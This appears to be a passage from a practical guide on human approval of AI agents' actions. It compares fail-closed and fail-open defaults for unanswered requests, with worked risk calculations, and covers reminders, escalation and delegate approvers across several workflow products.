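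The importance of the difference between approval and veto depends on whether anyone is paying attention. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) compares them for weapons that select targets. In that model, the two differ only in whether the chosen action needs the operator's response or goes ahead without one. But the model assumes that the operator weighs the evidence and makes a choice, which a manager who misses the request while on a plane does not do.

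Let *a* be the chance that the manager answers in time, and *d* the chance that a manager who answers spots a forged invoice. Under fail-closed, the company pays a forged invoice only if the manager answers and misses the forgery, which has probability *a*(1 − *d*). Under fail-open, it pays unless the manager answers and spots the forgery, which has probability 1 − *ad*. The difference is 1 − *a*, the chance that nobody answers in time. Suppose *d* is 0.8. On a weekday with *a* = 0.9, the company pays 18 percent of forged invoices under fail-closed and 28 percent under fail-open. On a Friday evening with *a* = 0.1, it pays 2 percent under fail-closed and 92 percent under fail-open.

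A veto can still be oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy in which a person "in the loop" is necessary for the output, while a person "on the loop" stands outside the normal process but can stop or change what it produces. The taxonomy counts only the second role as oversight proper, and under it a gate that people pass routinely provides no oversight. A fail-closed gate therefore ensures that an action runs only after someone approves it, but that person may not have checked it.

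Fail-closed gates and veto windows both become less reliable as agents improve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the "irony of automation", in which a more capable system makes it harder for people to intervene reliably. A manager who has seen 500 sound invoices in a row is poorly prepared to spot a forged one. If the manager stops paying attention and doesn't answer the request, a fail-closed gate delays the payment, while a veto window lets it through.

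### When the law treats silence as approval

Governments also have rules for unanswered requests. ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, distinguishes a negative model, in which an authority's silence counts as a refusal, from a positive model, in which it counts as approval. Most legal systems use both.

The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), usually called the Services Directive, applies the positive model to businesses that need official permission to provide a service. If the authority doesn't respond in time, the business has its authorization. Several conditions protect the public and the applicant:

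- The authority must set a reasonable period and publish it in advance.
- The period starts only when the authority has all the documents.
- The authority can extend it once, for a limited time, if the case is complex. It must give its reasons before the original period ends.
- The authority must acknowledge the application, stating the period and how the applicant can seek redress.
- A country can make different arrangements for overriding reasons of public interest, which include the legitimate interests of third parties.

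France has a broader rule. Since a law of November 2013, two months of silence from an authority has in principle meant acceptance, according to ACA-Europe, but only about 1,200 of some 3,600 listed procedures came under the new rule. A government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, lists exceptions for financial requests and for protecting civil liberties, national security and public order. Authorities must tell each applicant what silence will mean in their case.

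These laws exist to protect applicants from officials who don't do their job. The authority has a duty to answer, and the business may have a right to trade. An agent has no comparable right to an answer, and if it pays a forged invoice, the loss falls on the company whose manager was silent. The supplier and the employee who asked for the payment have an interest in a prompt answer. That is a reason to give the manager a deadline, but it doesn't settle what should happen if the manager misses it.

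The conditions are more useful than the analogy. A company that wants a fail-open default could start the clock only when the approver has the complete invoice, count only working hours, offer one extension, and state in the request what happens if nobody answers. HiveMQ's requests already state the default outcome, but its default wait of five minutes would hardly count as reasonable. France allows two months for an answer and requires an acknowledgment for every applicant, yet it still excludes requests for money from approval by silence.

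### How sure the agent would have to be

The third premise can be turned into a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is right, *H* the harm if it is wrong and the agent carries it out, and *W* the loss if it is right and the agent withholds it. A right action carried out and a wrong one withheld cost nothing. The expected loss is then (1 − *p*)*H* from proceeding and *pW* from withholding. Proceeding is better only if (1 − *p*)*H* < *pW*, which is the same as

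*p* > *H* / (*H* + *W*).

The figures below are illustrative, in dollars.

| Action | *H* | *W* | Proceed only if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $12,000 payment | 12,000 | 50 | 99.6% |
| A reversible setting | 500 | 2,000 | 20% |
| An emergency stop | 20,000 | 200,000 | 9.1% |

For the payment, *H* is the whole sum and *W* a late fee. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time isn't accurate enough to proceed, because proceeding has an expected loss of $120 and withholding one of $49.50. The threshold for proceeding doesn't depend much on the exact harm. If the bank could recover half the money, it would still be 99.2 percent. A bigger penalty for lateness would matter more. If the supplier would cancel a $5,000 discount over a late payment, the threshold would fall to about 71 percent.

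In the second case, an agent wants to send online orders to another warehouse because the usual one has stopped shipping. A needless switch costs $500 in extra postage before somebody switches back, and a weekend of late orders costs $2,000. If the agent is right nine times out of ten, proceeding loses $50 on average and withholding loses $1,800. Waiting until Monday for an answer therefore isn't worthwhile, but asking still is, because a manager who happens to be at work may know that the warehouse will reopen in an hour. Microsoft overlooks cases like this one when it argues that an action safe enough to run unanswered doesn't need a review.

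The formula accounts for consent only as a way to prevent mistakes. If a law, a contract or the company's own rules require a person to authorize the payment, a high *p* doesn't remove that requirement. The formula also compares only two options, and a company can often do better with a third.

### The emergency stop

In an example from HiveMQ's documentation, blocking the action is probably more dangerous than allowing it. An agent monitoring a production line finds that a measurement has failed its quality checks, and asks an operator for permission to stop the line. The operator can approve the stop, refuse it, or hold it and send a technician first. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent rejects its own request and the line keeps running.

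Line stops do have a high impact, which is why HiveMQ puts them in its strictest category. But if an unnecessary stop costs $20,000 in lost production, and failing to make a necessary one costs $200,000 in spoiled goods and damaged machinery, the agent should stop the line whenever the chance that a stop is needed exceeds 9.1 percent. At 60 percent, the expected loss is $120,000 if the line keeps running and $8,000 if the agent stops it.

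A fail-closed default keeps things as they are, so it is safe only if the current state is safe. Not paying an invoice leaves the money in the bank, but not stopping a production line can leave a faulty machine running. The examples of gated actions in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* include restarting a safety-critical industrial process, where silence would leave the process stopped, and permanently blocking a bank account, where silence could leave the account open to a thief.

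The length of the wait matters as well as the default. If damage builds up at $20,000 a minute, the full $200,000 is lost by the end of HiveMQ's ten-minute wait, and stopping the line then would prevent none of it. A one-minute timeout followed by a stop would limit the loss to $20,000. Even a minute is too long for some devices. Shneiderman gives airbags and pacemakers as examples of automation that leaves no time for a person to intervene, and says they need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

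Automatic protection can also go wrong. Shneiderman's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor. Boeing left the system out of the user manual and didn't train pilots to override it. An agent that stops a line on its own should therefore use more than one measurement, and operators should know how to override it. In some plants an abrupt stop is dangerous in itself, which raises *H* and may reverse the answer. Where a fault could injure someone, the plant needs a separate protective system that doesn't wait for an agent or a manager.

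### Why the agent's record can mislead

An agent that gets 99.8 percent of all payments right can still fall below the 99.6 percent threshold on the payments that need approval, because the gate selects the risky ones. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 payments and gets 20 wrong. The gate sends 500 to the manager, including 15 of the 20 mistakes, so the agent is right on only 97 percent of those. If each of the 500 were for $12,000 and nobody answered any of the requests, a fail-open default would lose $180,000 to wrong payments, while a fail-closed default would cost $24,250 in late fees.

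Silence can lower *p* further. It isn't evidence about the invoice if the manager is away, but some managers leave a request unanswered because something about it bothers them. If the manager fails to answer 20 percent of requests for sound payments and 50 percent of requests for bad ones, *p* falls from 97 percent before the wait to about 93 percent after it, since 0.97 × 0.2 / (0.97 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 0.93.

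Showing that *p* is high enough takes a lot of evidence. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.4 percent of gated payments are wrong, a company would have to check about 750 of them and find no mistakes. A language model's confidence score for its own proposal cannot replace this evidence unless someone has compared such scores with whether the proposals turned out to be right.

Under fail-open, the outcome can also depend on when the agent sends its request. If the veto window is one hour and the manager works from nine to five on weekdays, a request sent at a random time in the week has a 73 percent chance of falling entirely outside the manager's working hours. A forged invoice that the manager would have caught at 10 a.m. on Tuesday gets paid at 7 p.m. on Friday. Anyone who learns about the default can exploit it by sending the forgery late on a Friday, so the payments that pass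 unseen may be worse than the average gated payment. Under fail-closed, bad timing can delay a payment but can't cause it to go through without approval.

### If people remove the gates

One objection to fail-closed defaults is that people whose work keeps stalling will switch off the approvals, as the ServiceNow user did when their agent wouldn't start, and then nobody reviews anything. A fail-open gate at least gives the manager a chance to object.

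Let *r* be the chance that people remove a fail-closed gate out of frustration, after which every forged invoice gets paid. By the formulas above, fail-open prevents more forged payments on the weekday (*a* = 0.9, *d* = 0.8) if *r* is above 12 percent, but on the Friday evening (*a* = 0.1) *r* would have to be above 92 percent. The objection is therefore strongest where managers nearly always answer, but few requests stall in those companies, so people have little reason to remove the gate. Where requests stall constantly, people do get frustrated, but a fail-open gate is barely better than none. It may even be worse in one respect, because the company's records still show an approval step and nobody knows that it has stopped working.

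A better response is to make blocking less disruptive. In Pan and Hou's *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent can work on other tasks or plan an alternative while an approval is pending, so one unanswered payment request needn't hold up the other 12 payments in the batch. The company can also require approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking forbidden actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically, and sending only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do.

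People approve mechanically when an agent sends too many requests, but an agent that sends too few may already have taken an irreversible step before it asks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the right balance as an unresolved research question. It also criticizes the requests themselves, because a person who sees only "allow this action?" can't tell what authority they are giving the agent.

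### Between acting and refusing

A company can often avoid the choice by having the agent take a smaller, reversible step. The agent could freeze a bank account until Monday instead of blocking it permanently, or prepare a supplier transfer for the manager to release instead of sending it.

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026) builds the second idea into the server that carries out an agent's requests. If the agent requests an action that isn't allowed to run automatically, the server saves a draft and returns it with a code giving the reason. An administrator can permit automatic execution, but only for listed tools and for a limited time, and a high-risk action also needs a written justification. A finance manager leaving on Friday could use such a permission to consent in advance to the agent paying the electricity bill over the weekend, within limits the manager had chosen.

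When leaving things as they are is dangerous, the agent needs a safe fallback. On the production line, it might slow the machine and set the suspect goods aside while it waits for an answer on whether to stop the machine completely. HiveMQ's "send technician first" would be a sensible fallback, but only an operator who answers can select it. Makers can't set it as a timeout outcome, so the fallback has to be a separate action that runs before the request.

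All of this requires a default for each action, which HiveMQ allows. One company might choose these:

| Action | While the request is pending | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $12,000 to a supplier | Prepare the transfer | Keep it as a draft and don't pay |
| Send orders to another warehouse | Leave the setting alone for one hour | Switch, and tell the manager how to switch back |
| Permanently block a bank account | Freeze the account | Keep it frozen until a set review date |
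| Stop a production line | Slow the line and set suspect goods aside | Stop after one minute |

The setting names are easy to misread in the last case. For HiveMQ's emergency stop, "continue" stops the production line and "reject" keeps it running, because both settings refer to the agent's proposed action. A maker who reads them from the machine's point of view will choose the wrong one. Letting a test request expire would reveal the mistake before anyone relies on the default.

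## Reminders and escalation to another approver

The default outcome applies only if nobody answers before the deadline, and until then the software can keep trying to get an answer. A reminder repeats the notice to the same approver and leaves the request open. Escalation passes the request to another person because time has run out. If the finance manager overlooked the email about the $12,000 payment, a reminder may be enough, but a manager who isn't reading email will miss the reminder too.

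An escalation can reassign an approval request or send it to additional people. ServiceNow's *Create Approval Rule form*, updated on 12 March 2026, defines escalation as reassigning a request when the original approver hasn't acted in time. Infor's business software instead adds new people to an overdue task's distribution list, according to *Configuring escalation and reminders*, and they can then act on the task.

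Other companies use "escalation" differently. EmpowerID makes software for managing who has access to what, and one of the actions in its *Escalations* only emails the approver's manager. EmpowerID doesn't say that the manager can then answer the request, so the email may only put pressure on the approver. UiPath, which makes automation software, calls any request from an agent to a person an escalation, including the first. A UiPath agent can therefore escalate a request and still have nobody else to ask if the first person doesn't answer.

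### Timers that end a task and timers that don't

In many workflow products, reminders and deadlines both come from timers attached to a person's task. UiPath's *Time and reminders* describes two types in Maestro, the company's product for coordinating people, agents and other software:

- When a non-interrupting timer runs out, it starts a side step, such as an email, and the task stays open.
- When an interrupting timer runs out, it ends the task and the process continues on another path.

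IBM's workflow software offers the same choice through an "Interrupt Activity" check box, according to IBM's *Modeling delays, escalations, and timeouts by using timer events*.

In a UiPath process that waits for documents, non-interrupting timers send a gentle reminder after three days and an urgent one after seven. An interrupting timer closes the case after ten days in total. If the documents arrive before then, the process goes on to review them.

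If a maker puts the reminder on an interrupting timer, the manager gets an email about a task that has just closed. If the deadline is on a non-interrupting timer, the process may cancel the payment but leave the manager's task open, so the manager can still click "Approve".

According to Oracle's *Configure Task Escalation or Expiration*, an escalated task waits for its new assignee, but an expired task gets the state "Completed", with "Expired" as a sub-state, and the process moves to its next activity. Expiration doesn't reject the request, so if the next activity is a payment and nothing checks for approval first, the payment goes through without anyone having approved it.

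### UiPath's task timer and its agents

UiPath also has a simpler timer for tasks in Action Center, the inbox where people answer requests from its software. Makers can set it from 15 minutes to 90 days. In December 2025, UiPath's *Configuring task timer* listed two actions the software could take when time ran out: notify the assigned person or reassign the task. The current, undated version, *Configure task timer*, adds "Unassign", which removes the assignee, and "Auto Complete", which completes the task. It doesn't specify what answer an approval request gets when it is completed automatically, so makers should test this before using it for payments.

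A task has no timer after UiPath reassigns it. If a request moves from the manager to the finance director, the director has no deadline unless the maker builds one separately. The notification option alerts nobody if the task has no assignee.

It is unclear whether these timers work for requests from UiPath's agents. UiPath's *Escalations* explains how a maker chooses who receives an agent's request and whether the agent continues or ends after each possible answer. It describes no setting for a deadline, a reminder or a missing answer. The requests go to Action Center, but the task timer needs the ID of a task that the maker's workflow created, and UiPath doesn't explain how to get that ID for an agent's request.

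Since 24 July 2026, according to UiPath's *July 2026* (2026) release notes, makers can have an agent send the first request to a whole group, to the member with the fewest pending tasks, or to each member in turn. If five members take turns and one is on leave, every fifth request goes to the person who is away. The agent's language model can also choose the recipient, but if it finds no valid one, the task starts with no assignee.

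A company that needs a known deadline can put the approval in a Maestro process, between the agent's proposal and the payment, and attach both types of timer there. The process also requests approval itself, instead of relying on the agent to request it.

Maestro's case-management feature has timers for whole cases and for stages of a case. UiPath's *Setting SLAs and automated escalation rules* gives an insurance example in which a review stage has 24 hours. The claims officer gets a notice after 80 percent of that time, or 19.2 hours, and at 24 hours the software reassigns the case to a senior adjuster. These timers measure time in the stage rather than time spent waiting for an answer. If an agent spent 18 hours collecting evidence before it asked for approval, the approver would get the notice 72 minutes after the request and have six hours to answer before the software reassigned the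 case. Pausing a case also stops its timers, so the case won't escalate if the operator forgets to resume it.

### Reminders in Power Automate, ServiceNow and EmpowerID

Power Automate makers have long built reminders themselves. Microsoft's *Approval reminders using parallel branches* (2018) describes a flow with two branches. The first sends the request and sets the variable approvalDone to true when the answer arrives. The second waits a day, emails the approver, and repeats until the variable is true. For the Friday payment, this flow would email the manager at 6 p.m. on Saturday and Sunday, and the manager would find the request and two reminders on Monday morning.

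Microsoft's post assumes that the loop checks for an answer before each email. A reader commenting on EnjoySharePoint's *Power Automate Approval Reminder*, a third-party tutorial, reported that the loop checks only after sending the email, so a manager who approved within ten minutes would still get a reminder a day later. Checking the variable immediately before the email step prevents this whichever order the loop uses. Another reader built a loop that seemed to send an email every second.

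The tutorial now recommends two waits for the same approval instead of a loop. The first lasts two days. If it times out, the flow emails a reminder and waits another five days. If the second wait also times out, the next step doesn't run, because it requires the reminder stage to have succeeded or been skipped. The payment stays unsent, and the flow notifies nobody unless the maker adds a timeout branch to the second wait too.

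Escalation takes more work. According to EnjoySharePoint, an approver can reassign a Power Automate request but the requester can't, so a flow that escalates will probably have to send a second request. The first may stay in the manager's list.

ServiceNow's *Notifications in Advanced Approval Management*, updated on 6 April 2026, describes built-in reminders: a first one, later ones and a final one that can lead to escalation. If the request is escalated, ServiceNow then sends it to a new approver and notifies the original approver that their answer is no longer needed. An administrator has to turn on both reminders and escalation, according to ServiceNow's *Approval Configuration form*. These pages cover sales approvals, such as those for price quotes, and don't mention ServiceNow's supervised agents, whose questions only one named person can answer.

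EmpowerID's sample schedules end in an automatic decision. In one, the approver gets a reminder after 24 hours and the approver's manager gets an email after 48. After 72 hours, the software completes the task with a default decision that the maker chose. The sample for urgent requests has steps at 4, 8 and 12 hours, and the last one approves the request. If the company used it for the Friday payment, the reminder would go out at 10 p.m. and the email to the manager's boss at 2 a.m. The software would approve the payment at 6 a.m. on Saturday. Shortening the steps for urgent requests makes it more likely that all of them will pass overnight.

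### A schedule for the Friday payment

Suppose the company sends a reminder after two days, escalates to the finance director after four, and lets the request expire after seven. The results depend on how the company counts days. The working-day column is based on hours of nine to five, Monday to Friday.

| Step | Calendar days | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks the manager | Friday, 6 p.m. | Friday, 6 p.m. |
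| Reminder to the manager | Sunday, 6 p.m. | Tuesday, 5 p.m. |
| Escalation to the director | Tuesday, 6 p.m. | Thursday, 5 p.m. |
| Expiry and default outcome | Friday, 6 p.m. | Tuesday of the week after, 5 p.m. |

If the schedule uses calendar days, the reminder arrives on a Sunday evening, before the manager has had any working time to answer. How long the director has also depends on the day of the request. For the Friday request, the director has three working days, from Wednesday to Friday. If the agent had asked at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the director would receive the request on Friday morning and have one working day before it expired the following Monday.

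Counting in working days gives every approver the same time to respond, but the Friday request stays open for almost 11 days. That is within Power Automate's limit but perhaps not within the supplier's payment terms. If the payment is due on Wednesday, the company should count back from that deadline and escalate on Monday afternoon.

Some products let companies adjust the timing in these ways. Omada, another maker of access-management software, counts time in working hours and moves an overdue task to the assignee's manager after a reminder, according to Omada's *Escalation*. Splunk's security-automation product sets the time before an approval escalates by the event's severity, according to Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements*. For payments, the due date is probably a better guide to timing than the amount, since a large invoice may not be due for weeks.

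The last row of the table is still necessary because the director may not answer either. Escalation only makes the default outcome later and rarer. An organization can easily leave out this last step, as the Rochester Institute of Technology, a US university, did for invoices. According to its *AME Approval Workflow Notification Reminders and Timeouts*, as of July 2016 the university canceled one type of pay request after three reminders, but sent reminders about invoices every three days until somebody approved them, with no cutoff.

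### How often everyone is silent

If each approver answers in time with probability *a*, independently of the others, a chain of *n* approvers leaves a request unanswered with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*. With *a* = 0.8 and three approvers, that is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent.

Approvers in one company are seldom independent, because they have the same public holidays, the same month-end rush and the same email system. Let *s* be the probability that something silences all of them at once. The probability of no answer becomes

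*u* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)^*n*.

| Approvers in the chain | No answer if independent | No answer with a 10% chance of shared silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.1% |

With 500 requests a year and three approvers, about 4 requests go unanswered in the first case and 54 in the second. Part of the increase comes from each approver answering less often, 72 percent of the time instead of 80. But if each approver still answered 80 percent of requests overall, counting the shared holiday, 10.1 percent of requests would still go unanswered by all three, and adding approvers could not bring that share below *s*.

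Several approvers can fail to answer for the same technical reason. UiPath's *August 2026* (2026) release notes warned that people couldn't receive or answer actionable notifications in Outlook until their organization's Microsoft 365 administrator gave a new consent, which was due by 26 August. If a company relied on those emails and missed the deadline, a request escalated from a manager to a director by the same route would have reached neither of them.

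The company can reduce *s* by adding an approver in another country or by sending the escalation through another channel. Adding a fourth approver in the same office hardly reduces it. Counting only working days also helps with holidays, because the timeout pauses while everyone is away, but the supplier then waits longer.

### Evidence from code review

The best evidence here that reminders work comes from software development before enterprise agents were common. In *Nudge*, Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues (2020) studied Microsoft's pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before the author adds them to the main code. The researchers built a service that predicted how long each pull request should take and flagged those that took longer.

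Over nine months, the service flagged 12,356 pull requests in 147 code repositories and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. The first group got no reminders, and the second got reminders based only on the predicted time. For the third, the service also identified whether the author or a reviewer was causing the delay, addressed the reminder to that person, and withheld it if there had been recent activity.

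| Group | Pull requests | Average time from opening to closing |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 3,856 | 197.2 hours |
| Reminder based on time | 4,117 | 112.6 hours |
| Reminder to the person responsible | 4,383 | 77.7 hours |

The simple reminder cut the average time by 43 percent and the targeted one by 61 percent. Of the reminders that developers rated, they marked 53 percent of the simple ones as unhelpful, but only 22 percent of the targeted ones. Some complaints about the simple version came from pull request authors who were waiting for a reviewer. The researchers examined 200 pull requests that had been open for at least two weeks and found that 130 were waiting for the author and 70 for a reviewer.

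A finance manager who hasn't answered the agent's request may have read it and be waiting for the supplier to confirm an account number. Another reminder to the manager would then achieve little. If the request let the manager answer "waiting for the supplier", the software could send the reminder to the supplier instead.

The trial has limits as a guide to approvals. A pull request counted as closed whether the author merged or abandoned it, so the shorter times don't all represent approvals. Maddila and colleagues sent only one reminder per pull request, so the result doesn't support daily reminders. They also didn't measure whether people reviewed less carefully, and acknowledged that some might have rushed. Microsoft extended the service to about 8,000 repositories in 2021 and sent 210,000 reminders, but there was no comparison group.

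Meta (2022) tested a similar program, Nudgebot, which picked the reviewers most likely to respond to a slow code change and sent them a chat message. The average wait for review fell by 7 percent, and the share of changes that waited more than three days fell by 12 percent. Meta's smaller figures aren't comparable with Microsoft's because Meta's average covers all code changes, most of which never needed a reminder, while Microsoft's covers only overdue ones.

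Meta also tracked how long reviewers spent looking at each change, because that time would fall if they began approving without reading. Its 2022 post doesn't give the result for Nudgebot, which Meta also described in a separate publication. A company that adds reminders to its payment approvals could likewise measure how long approvers spend looking at each request.

Neither experiment involved agents, and the effect could be smaller for them. A developer who ignores a pull request keeps a colleague waiting, and the colleague will probably bring it up. An agent can also send far more requests than a colleague would.

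### What reminders and escalation cost

Reminders add to the volume of messages that made the manager miss the request. The agent described earlier sends 40 requests a day, and approvers never answer one in twenty. If each open request triggers a daily reminder with no end date, after 20 working days the approvers also get 40 reminders a day about old requests. A single daily list would be easier to read. ServiceNow can combine several requests to one approver into a single email, but it sends each reminder separately. The combined email also has a link that approves everything at once, which saves time by making it easy to approve requests without reading them.

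When a request has several approvers, reminders should go only to those who haven't answered. An EnjoySharePoint reader had a flow that kept reminding all reviewers until the last one responded, which caused "confusion and annoyance".

If an agent asks a whole group at once to get a faster answer, each member may leave the request to the others. If one named person answers 80 percent of the time, three people asked together are more likely to produce an answer only if each still answers more than about 42 percent of the time. Asking one named person first, and the next only after a set time, keeps it clear whose turn it is.

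Escalation also tends to send requests upward, to people who know less about them. The finance director may never have heard of the supplier. Suppose the manager and the director each answer in time with probability 0.8, but the manager spots 80 percent of forged invoices and the director only 50 percent. The chance that the company pays a forged invoice then depends on both the chain and the default:

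| Approvers | Fail-closed | Fail-open |
|---|---|---|
| Manager only | 16% | 36% |
| Manager, then director | 24% | 28% |

Under fail-closed, escalation increases the risk of paying a forged invoice, because a second approver might approve one that would otherwise have expired. Under fail-open, it reduces that risk, because even a careless approver may reject an invoice that would otherwise be paid unchecked. A company using fail-closed has to weigh the extra risk against the late payments that escalation prevents.

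The manager may also have stayed silent because of doubts that the director doesn't know about. The escalated request should therefore include the invoice, the agent's checks, any comments from the manager, and a note that it was escalated because time ran out. The director should be able to send it back. The new approver's familiarity with the work matters more than their rank, provided they have the authority to approve the amount. UiPath's insurance example follows this principle by reassigning claims to a senior adjuster. If the company knows the manager will be on leave, it can name a substitute in advance and avoid the wait.

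If a request is copied to a second approver, the two approvers can disagree. Suppose the director approves the invoice at 10:00 on Wednesday, and the manager, who has just returned, recognizes it as a forgery and refuses it at 10:01. If the software acts on the first answer, the payment goes out. A safer rule for payments is that either person's refusal stops the payment until the money has left the bank, and that the software checks for refusals immediately before sending it.

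ServiceNow's method avoids most such conflicts by taking the request away from the original approver. But the manager who recognizes the forgery on Wednesday may then be unable to reject the request, and needs another way to stop the payment, such as a phone number for the accounts team.

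## Substitutes for approvers who are away

When a finance manager books two weeks of leave, the company knows in advance that the manager will not answer requests. It can give a substitute, called a delegate in most products, the manager's authority to approve for those two weeks. Requests then go to the substitute without waiting for an escalation.

A manager who picks a well-informed deputy can't assume that the deputy will also get escalated requests. In older SAP software for controlling access to systems, an approver can delegate for a set period, but according to SAP's *My Work*, an escalated request may go to an alternate approver instead.

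Reassignment moves a single existing request to someone else. The approver usually has to do it, so it doesn't help once they are unreachable. Sending a request to a group isn't substitution either, because every member has the authority to answer at any time.

### How a substitution works

ServiceNow's version is typical. According to *Delegate approvals and tasks to another user*, updated on 12 March 2026, approvers open their profile, choose an active user, and enter start and end dates. They then tick what to hand over: approvals, assigned tasks, email notifications or meeting invitations. If they tick approvals but not "All notifications", the substitute doesn't receive the approvals. If they tick both, the substitute also gets copies of emails such as "Incident assigned to you", which can confuse someone who doesn't know about the arrangement.

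Other products differ on several points.

**Who names the substitute.** In Sage Intacct, an accounting product, an administrator assigns the substitute and the approver only sets the dates, according to Sage Intacct's *Approval delegation*. In Utah's state government, approvers typically choose someone in their reporting chain and should tell that person first, according to the Utah Division of Finance's *Setting up a delegate approver QRG*. SAP's older process software also lets a colleague take over tasks in an emergency, according to SAP's *Using the Business Process Management (BPM) Inbox*. This covers a manager who falls ill without naming a substitute.

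ChartHop's *Approval delegates* describes a substitution in its personnel software that, by default, lasts until the approver removes it. This suits a chief of staff who handles approvals all year, but it is a poor default for vacation cover because a manager who forgets to remove the substitute leaves a second person with authority to approve requests indefinitely. Salesforce includes a delegated approver as standard, and *Approvals Pro Setup and Configuration Guide* describes an add-on that offers planned delegation for vacations.

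When an approver is away, Sage Intacct reroutes only new requests. Microsoft's approvals kit, a package for building approval processes, does the same, according to Microsoft's *Setup out of office and delegation*. ServiceNow's page doesn't cover requests that were already pending when the absence began.

**Whether the original approver can still answer.** In Sage Intacct, approvers no longer see rerouted requests in their own list. *Action CoverCreateActionControl*, from the workflow vendor WEBCON, describes two kinds of substitution. In one, the absent person keeps the task and the substitute gets an additional one. In the other, the substitute works with the absent person's privileges. The first kind lets a manager who checks email on vacation refuse a suspicious invoice, but the software needs the same rule for conflicting answers as it does after an escalation.

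The approval record should identify the person who answered, the person they answered for, and the substitution that allowed it. If it shows only the absent manager's name, an auditor will conclude that the manager approved a payment while on leave. ServiceNow reportedly keeps the manager as the approver and notes in the history that the substitute acted on the manager's behalf.

### Whether substitution covers an agent's requests

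Most of these features predate enterprise agents. Whether they work for an agent depends mainly on how it requests approval. If an agent enters a purchase in the accounting system and submits it for approval as an employee would, the usual substitution should apply, because the system chooses a substitute based on who the approver is, not who made the request. If the agent instead pauses for approval in its own software, that software might not check the accounting system's list of substitutes.

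| Feature | Covers an agent's request? |
|---|---|
| ServiceNow delegates | The page doesn't mention agents. Only the person in the "Supervised by" field can answer a supervised agent's questions |
| Sage Intacct delegation | Probably, if the agent submits an ordinary purchase or journal entry |
| SAP substitution rules | Probably, if the agent's request becomes an ordinary task in the inbox |
| Salesforce delegated approver | Probably, in the classic approval processes |
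| Microsoft approvals kit | The page doesn't mention agents |
| Multistage approvals in Copilot Studio | Built for agent flows, but with no documented substitution |
| Microsoft Foundry | Built for agents, but the developer has to supply the substitution |

Salesforce has since introduced a new framework. *Salesforce Flow Approval Processes*, an independent guide, says it replaced the classic processes from spring 2025. A company that builds a new approval step for an agent will probably use that framework, and should test whether an existing delegate receives the requests.

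It is unclear how ServiceNow handles substitutes, even for ordinary approvals. Users in *Approval Delegation*, a thread on ServiceNow's forum, disagreed about whether the software checks for a substitute before it sends a request. One suggested that workflow builders look up the substitute themselves and send the request to that person. This method works in almost any product if the customer keeps a table of approvers, substitutes and dates, which the workflow reads just before sending a request.

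Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and hosting agents, leaves even more to the customer. Bertram (2026) notes in *Azure Human Approvals* that Foundry has no approver role and no built-in record of approvals, so the developer's own program has to decide who may answer. Bertram also warns against letting people answer with a shared key, because anyone with the key could approve a refund. A manager who gives a colleague the key before going on vacation has appointed a substitute with no end date, and a record of the approval can't show which of them answered.

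### Microsoft's missing delegation feature

In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that it expected to add reminders and delegation to approvals in agent flows, but it doesn't appear to have done so. The notice of general availability for October 2025, which itelio reproduced, lists only stages and conditions as main features. By March 2026, Microsoft's statement was gone from the documentation, now titled *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)*, which describes neither feature and still carries the preview label. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists no delegation of approvals from September 2025 to May 2026, although its entry for December is blank. The September 2026 roadmap entry for approving single tool calls doesn't mention substitutes either.

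Approvers can reassign requests one at a time. The approver opens the request and enters another person's email address, according to Microsoft's archived 2018 release note *Approval reassignment*. The Approvals app in Teams also shows requests from flows (Microsoft's *Manage your approvals from the approvals app in Teams*) and has a Reassign button (BrightWork's *Approvals in Microsoft Teams*). A flow can't reassign a request with Power Automate's standard Teams actions, so Matthew Devaney's *Reassign An Approval In Power Automate* has the flow send a web request directly to the Teams approvals service.

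An approver who reassigns a request types in the new address, so the request can go to someone who has no authority over payments. SharePains' *How to Cancel workflows and Reassign approvals in Microsoft Flow* (2019) advises makers to compare the person who answered with the person they assigned. For a payment, the flow should also check that the new person is allowed to approve that amount, and stop if not.

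Sending the request to a group is often the easiest alternative. Under the "First to respond" type, one answer from any approver completes the request, according to Microsoft's *Get started with approvals*. Microsoft explains elsewhere that if a maker sends a request to two groups and requires everyone to respond, one approval from each group is enough. A payment that needs consent from both finance and purchasing therefore doesn't depend on any one person being at work. Nobody should belong to both groups, though, because one person's approval might count for both. A group also keeps working when people change jobs, as long as somebody updates the membership.

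The drawback of sending a request to several people is that the first answer counts, even if it comes from the person who knows least. Copilot Studio's request for information processes only the first response, so a colleague who spots a mistake can't correct it by answering the same request. In *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, Kyndryl, an IT services company whose agents can send approval requests to groups, advises against large groups unless every member is expected to act.

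Multistage approvals can also include an AI stage, in which a model approves or rejects the request. This stage doesn't depend on a person being available, but the approval stalls if the company runs out of the credits that pay for it. Microsoft recommends that financial transactions still go through a human stage. Replacing an absent manager with a model would remove the person the approval step was meant to involve.

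### When the substitute is also away

Suppose the finance manager is on leave from 3 to 14 August and names the finance director as substitute, but the director is on leave from 10 to 21 August. Requests for the manager's approval go unanswered from the 10th to the 14th unless someone covers for the director too.

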